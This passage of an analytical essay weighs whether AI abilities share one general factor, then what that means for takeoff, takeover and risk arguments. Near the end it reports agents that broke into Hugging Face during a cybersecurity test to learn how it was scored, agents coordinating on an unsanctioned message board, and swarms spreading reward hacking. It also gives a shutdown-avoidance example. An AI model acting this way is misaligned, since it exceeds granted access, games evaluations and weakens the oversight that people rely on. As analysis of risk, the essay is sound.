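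Evidence for a general factor is weaker in animals. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive measures. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they called "relatively weak support" for general intelligence. By the formula above, ten tests with that average correlation would give a first component that explains about 27% of the variance. Some of the weakness may come from the tests. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, point out that unreliable tasks can hide a general factor, and it is difficult to get a dog to try equally hard every time.

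A missing common factor wouldn't rule out a common mechanism. Correlations depend on how individuals differ, so a mechanism that every individual has to the same degree won't show up in them. If a hundred laptops had identical processors, but some had worn batteries and others had faulty screens, their scores on different tests might hardly correlate, even though each laptop's processor does all its computing.

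### Factor analysis of language models

Researchers have done the same kind of analysis on AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of mental tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks for 96 configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two. The benchmarks ranged from graduate-level science questions to tasks that imitate paid professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, about twice the usual human figure.

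Zhu found no second factor that stood out from chance. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, and the second for as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, which random numbers could easily exceed. The four benchmarks of economically useful work didn't form a factor of their own. There was still a little structure beyond the general factor. A plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in models' scores on the economic benchmarks, and three factors predicted 81%, though the average did better under a different family of prediction methods.

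Other analyses have found hints of a second dimension, but it differs between them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, and a second, with 7%, separated school arithmetic and coding from competition mathematics and hard science. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a much larger set of benchmarks, the first component accounts for about half the variation. The second is of borderline significance, and models score high on it if they are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". This component seems to reflect one company's priorities more than a distinct mental ability.

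The large first factor may also appear simply because newer models tend to have more computing power, more data and better training. In the same way, vocabulary and long-jump scores would correlate strongly among children aged four to sixteen, because older children are better at both. Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies tune them for the same well-known benchmarks. After he removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A similar correction by Zhu reduced the general factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of the reduction was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on another leaderboard seemed to be largely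 a stand-in for model size.

Scale is an ambiguous explanation, though. If a company trains a larger model on the same text by the same method and it improves at everything, that is some evidence for a common mechanism. But if the company also pays for new mathematics problems, coding exercises and experts from every profession, the scores could rise together simply because it paid for each improvement separately.

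Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, and says benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. It counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent world, but companies might buy this data even if each purchase improved everything else too.

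### Jagged abilities

The strong general factor seems to conflict with what many users notice about AI systems. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes systems that do advanced mathematics but make mistakes when a school problem is changed slightly. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, yet researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse when problems contained such details. Mitchell argues that in people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but that this isn't so in AI.

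Models can be this jagged even when their benchmark scores are highly correlated. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 97 in mathematics and 5, 15 and 30 at office work. The correlation is about 0.98, although every model is far better at mathematics. Factor analysis usually begins by putting all the tests on a common scale, which removes this kind of gap. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the related point that g describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is.

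Results from late 2026 are still very uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). It scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that figure, along with 41.3% for Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2.

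The best of these systems still falls short of the professional on most projects, so being superb at mathematics doesn't guarantee that a system can do competent freelance work. But a score of 41.3% doesn't show that the model is narrower than a person, because the projects come from many fields, including architecture, animation and game design. A good architect who had to do all of them would probably score much lower.

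ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to results from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The perfect score shows that the model can handle every kind of game in the test with the right software around it, but not that it can do so in any setup. The gap of about 30 points might mean that the standard setup hindered the model unnecessarily, or that the adapted one handled part of the task for it.

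AI systems have improved very quickly on these weak spots. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the test's games, while the leading models scored under 1% at its release. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test on which the best agent scored 2.5%. The best score on FrontierMath's top tier was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Those early scores were not signs of a permanent limit. But fast progress is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it looks, because every company can also use a published benchmark to choose what to work on next.

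### What counts as general

Whether a system with such a profile has general intelligence depends on the definition. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating systems separately on performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). A chess engine is superhuman but narrow, and they classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging but general. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few terrible results needn't lower its rating.

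*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. A system with full marks on everything else would score 90% and still be unable to remember the previous day's work. The ten separate scores are therefore more informative than the total.

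Legg and Hutter's measure, the DeepMind grid and the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues all rate what a system achieves. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two students get the same mark in Latin, one after 50 hours of study and the other after 5,000, the first scores higher on Chollet's definition. On this view, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is hard to interpret unless we know how much relevant training the newer models had.

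The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system must handle unexpected problems in limited time and learn from its experience. A program with every answer stored in advance would get full marks on any benchmark but have no intelligence by this definition. For Wang, the important question about a language model is how well it keeps learning once it is in use, which a single test score barely measures.

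### Realists and pluralists

Researchers' views of what intelligence is also affect how they read the same results. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish "realists", who think intelligence is one universal capacity, from "pluralists", who think it is many capacities tied to particular settings. They allow for positions in between. Their analysis covers published arguments and is not a survey, so it doesn't show how many researchers hold each view.

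When larger models do better on many tasks, realists see progress toward a general capacity, and pluralists see better pattern matching on tests that people chose. When a model fails, realists tend to expect that more training or an added component will fix it, while pluralists suspect a basic mismatch with human thinking. Oldenburg and colleagues cite GPT-4, which researchers at Microsoft described in 2023 as an early form of AGI. They counter such claims with a comparison that Mitchell quoted in 2021, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims progress toward landing on the moon.

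The speed of recent AI progress counts against pluralists who treated particular failures as permanent. It counts much less against those who claim only that abilities are separate, because companies could have improved them one at a time.

A better test would be to train a model heavily on one skill and see whether it improves at something unrelated. Epoch AI similarly suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

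## What the answer changes in arguments about AI takeoff and risk

Benchmark scores haven't settled whether AI abilities share one mechanism. The prediction of a sudden takeoff inside one company depends on the answer, but the worry that an AI with the wrong goal would try to gain power mostly doesn't.

### Recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI helps make more capable AI, which then helps even more with the next improvement. A rapid rise from about human level to far above it is called a fast takeoff, or "foom".

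Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about foom on their shared blog in late 2008, and the posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky's case had three premises: an AI will become good enough at AI research to improve its own design, each improvement will make it better at finding the next, and one project can go through many rounds of this before anyone else catches up.

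He explained the feedback with bonds. If a bond pays $10 a year and you spend the interest, you have received $30 after three years. If you buy more bonds with the interest, the payments grow each year. The equation y = m·t becomes dy/dt = m·y, and growth changes from linear to exponential. Humans have used their knowledge to find more knowledge, but their brains have stayed much the same, while an AI that rewrote itself would also improve the system that does the thinking.

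Yudkowsky expected a self-improvement loop either to fizzle or to explode, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. For example, a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, can optimise itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and then stop improving. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he agreed that most AIs wouldn't take off. A commenter replied that it was then an open question which ones would.

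The gap between fizzling and exploding is wider than Yudkowsky suggested. Suppose ability y grows at a rate of y^a. If a is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time, and if a is exactly 1, it grows exponentially. If a is between 0 and 1, ability still rises without limit, but its percentage growth slows down. When a is one half, for example, ability eventually quadruples each time the elapsed time doubles. Progress would therefore be long and steady across a wide range of diminishing returns. Yudkowsky didn't think, however, that anyone could describe a real AI by solving such equations.

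Hanson preferred historical evidence, such as the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was well ahead of others, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project wasn't recursive enough, because better tools didn't change his team's brains.

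### How local would it be?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their posts suggest. Hanson described Yudkowsky's claim as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected pushing an AI to the critical point to take some years, and that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson accepted that the whole world economy might start growing very quickly. In a live 2011 debate, which is included in their book, he said the issue was how local the growth would be.

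Faster chips don't give one team a lead if every team can buy them. Hanson argued that a team could pull far ahead only by finding a few very powerful insights into the architecture of thinking in general. If there are many small insights instead, a team and its rival might each have thirty that the other lacks. The common-mechanism claim matters most here because a team that greatly improved a shared mechanism would gain an advantage in everything, but a team that improved one of many parts would not.

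Hanson also wrote in 2023 that in earlier revolutions large parts of the world grew together. A commenter in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* disagreed and pointed out that humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in East Africa and that the other hominids are now gone. The correction is fair, although the "local" growth in that case was a species spreading over many thousands of years rather than a single project.

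The feedback doesn't require a common mechanism, because AI research consists of tasks such as writing code, choosing experiments and designing chips, and a different program could do each one. Running more AIs could also substitute for making each one more capable. Xinzhiyuan's *Google Announces a 30,000-Character Roadmap* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper on this by Legg, Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind. If a thousand human-level AIs multiplied tenfold every year, there would be a hundred million after five years. If they shared what they knew and thought a hundred times faster than people, they could together amount to a superintelligence even if no single model became cleverer.

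### Bottlenecks

Chollet made a different argument against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He thinks that a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He also argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet its progress had stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists grew enormously. Yudkowsky replied that we can't learn what better brains would do from a history in which human brains didn't change.

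Chollet's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes that half ten times faster. The whole project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. If abilities are separate and uneven, people will keep doing the tasks that AI does badly, and those tasks will limit how fast the project goes. Uneven abilities might therefore delay a takeoff but also make it more sudden, because progress could speed up abruptly once AI can do the last slow task too.

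Google DeepMind's statements show how hard it is to measure how much AI speeds up AI progress. In October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. On 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

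Part of the conflict may be over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement." Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. Under that definition, AI could be helping a great deal without changing the trend, particularly if each advance is harder to find than the last. In August, Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, compared using models to design parts of other models to using steam engines to build the next steam engines. He said the technology was still far from redesigning itself independently, according to Bao Yilong's *Google DeepMind Executive Calls AI Spending the Biggest Scientific Bet in Human History* (2026), another Chinese report. At the same event, researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI predicted that recursive self-improvement would arrive in 2027 or 2028.

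The October statement deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark because only the statement came with measurements. It is evidence against an intelligence explosion already being under way at that lab, but weaker evidence about what will happen when humans no longer need to steer most of the changes.

### Multiplying seven assumptions

Shapira puts the chance that AI dooms humanity at around 50%, and Hanson puts it below 1%, according to Shapira, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*. Hanson reaches his figure by listing what would have to happen in a foom disaster:

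1. A weak system improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
3. It becomes more capable across many domains.
4. It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
5. It doesn't serve its creators or human masters.
6. Its values change from those of its creators.
7. No other AI notices and opposes its grab for power.

In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira gives each of the seven assumptions an illustrative probability of 50%, which is not Hanson's own estimate. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson called the overall probability "much less than one percent". He argued that technologies rarely advance in big jumps, improve abilities broadly or stay secret within one project for long, and that a technology that did all three would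 be even rarer.

Shapira objected that anybody can make a position look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. Safety, for instance, might require excellent security at the labs and regulators who pause AI at the right moments. He added that the assumptions aren't independent. If a system has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that people don't share, monitoring has probably failed. Hanson asked him to name the underlying event that would make all the assumptions true together.

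A powerful common mechanism is a good candidate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one exists, and that each assumption has a 90% chance of coming true if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each assumption still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all seven come true is now ½ × (0.9^7 + 0.1^7), or about 24%, roughly thirty times what it was before.

That example is too generous to Shapira, because a common mechanism wouldn't obviously affect all seven assumptions. It would make improvement faster and broader, which would leave owners and rival AIs less time to react. It wouldn't directly give the system its own goals, change its values or make it disobey. If the mechanism links only the other four assumptions, the chance that all seven hold is ½ × (0.9^4 + 0.1^4) × 0.5^3, or about 4%.

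Multiplying Hanson's probabilities is valid if each 50% assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, but he would then have to defend the later figures on that basis. It is hard to justify giving monitoring the same chance of success against a system that has just improved by orders of magnitude as against an ordinary one. His list also describes only one route to disaster, so a low probability for that route doesn't show that misuse or a gradual loss of control to many AIs is unlikely.

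Whether general intelligence is one capacity or many also affects how much warning people would get. Hanson would watch how quickly AI takes over jobs, and he expects an acceleration to last something like five years rather than a weekend. Shapira compares this to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution, when the tigers' genes would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to adapt. If AI masters abilities one at a time, it will tend to take over jobs one at a time too, and people should be able to see the change in the data years ahead, but if a single improvement raises all of its abilities, much of the warning could come too late.

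### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a reason to link the remaining assumptions about goals and values to capability. He predicted a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on but its alignment (its tendency to do what its makers intend) fails to carry over.

His argument assumes that competence in very different fields has a common core, that training on enough hard problems will eventually find it, and that the good behaviour developers see in training has shallower causes. The usual explanation for the difference is that mistakes about facts get corrected because they lead to failures, such as a bridge collapsing when an engineer is wrong about steel, but no experiment fails just because a competent AI wants something its makers don't. Better reasoning about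 evidence also helps across fields, from building bridges to developing medicines and predicting markets.

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet the people it produced don't make that their goal. Few men with healthy sperm are eager to donate it, although they could have dozens of children that way with little effort.

The turn would be sharp only if different skills share a common mechanism. If skill at biology, hacking and persuasion each came from separate training, developers could test and correct an AI's behaviour in one field before it became dangerous in the next. They would lose that opportunity if one advance improved all three skills together.

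Quintin Pope argued against the comparison with evolution in 2023. People learn far more in a lifetime than natural selection can add to their genes in a generation, but for most of prehistory nearly all of that learning was lost when they died. Like Hanson, he attributes the later surge in human abilities to culture rather than to a sudden improvement in the brain. AI developers don't discard almost everything a model learns and start again from a tiny genome, so a small change couldn't cause a comparable surge by preserving learning that used to be lost.

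This is a strong objection to the evolutionary example, but it doesn't refute the prediction. Pope allowed that AI might still take off quickly by contributing to AI research or seeking out its own training data. But without the example, Soares's case depends on a common core that nobody has identified, and on a difference between capabilities and alignment that researchers would have to demonstrate in AI systems.

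### Why many goals lead to the same steps

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it. The argument assumes that a system plans toward a goal and understands the world well enough to see what would help. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

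Most goals would give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. For example, suppose shutting down leads to one outcome, and staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best for its goal, the agent will prefer to stay on in nine cases out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

The weak point is the assumption that the goals are equally likely. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they can train an AI to accept shutdown or to finish a small task with few resources. We can learn about the range of possible goals from the count, but much less about any particular AI. Taking resources also has downsides, so an agent whose only goal is to add up a column of figures has little reason to seize a data centre.

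None of this requires a single scale of intelligence. An AI that is very good at hacking but very bad at animation has as much use for extra computing power as one that excels at both. It needs enough breadth to recognise useful opportunities and enough skill to take them.

An incident that fits the pattern occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Access to Hugging Face's computers was a means to that end. This is evidence that agents will seek access they weren't given, but not that they will resist shutdown.

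### Services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be an agent. His 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services described a large collection of systems, each with a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a protein. One service would develop new services. Together, the systems could do every task people want done and help to improve AI, without one agent that had goals for the world as a whole.

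Drexler makes a similar case in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*. He writes that we call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults because of what they can do. Humans always combine learning with acting, but AI developers can separate them by training and testing a system before deploying it. He accepts that powerful agents are possible but thinks their added value is "surprisingly small", because other arrangements can do as much and are easier to manage. He applies the breadth claim to the collection of AI systems as a whole, and his proposal doesn't require a common mechanism within it.

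One reply is that customers want general agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that a system that acts on its own will outcompete one that waits for a person to approve each step. Most people with a project would also rather hand it to one assistant than coordinate many services.

The products of 2026 mostly support that reply. The leading companies sell general models that carry out long tasks as agents, which suggests that the value of agents isn't small. But these agents often work in teams that look more like Drexler's picture. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The job had a clear end, a person was in charge and software checked the result, but the workers were general agents rather than narrow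 services.

If there are many AI systems and none is far ahead of the rest, one AI's mistake can't decide everything, and people can use one AI to check another. Hanson adds that rivals would resist a power grab. When Shapira describes an AI manipulating everyone on the internet at once, Hanson answers that this might work "if there was only one of them", but not with billions at similar levels. He points out that companies are already much better than their customers at marketing and product design, and that competition keeps them in check. Shapira replies that companies are only mildly superintelligent, because they still depend on human brains.

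Competition protects people only if the systems don't share the same faults or join forces. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the Hugging Face attack. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports experiments in which 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A group of such agents would provide fewer independent checks than it has members.

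Even well-behaved systems could leave people with little power if AIs did nearly all the useful work. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that a takeoff spread across the whole economy would still leave behind everyone with a biological brain. Hanson proposes keeping humans and AIs in the same legal, financial and political systems, so that AIs have reasons not to disrupt those systems. Shapira doubts that the stronger side would keep to the shared rules. One of the three main claims in his *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026) is that "even with aligned ASI [artificial superintelligence], the equilibrium is lethal". This danger, if real, doesn't depend on there being a single agent or a single scale of intelligence.

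| Argument | What it depends on | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Breadth across research tasks | AI already helps, but Google DeepMind measured no significant speed-up by October 2026 |
| One project takes off alone | A common mechanism that one team can improve before rivals copy it | Possible, with no clear sign of it so far |
| Hanson's estimate below 1% | Assumptions that stay unlikely even when the others come true | In the examples above, a common mechanism raises 0.8% to between 4% and 24% |
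| Sharp left turn | A common mechanism, and alignment that generalises less well | Human evolution is weak evidence for it |
| Instrumental convergence | Breadth and the pursuit of goals | Sound for many possible goals; training decides how far it applies to a given AI |
| Drexler's services | Breadth across many systems | Agent teams partly fit it, but the systems in them are general agents |
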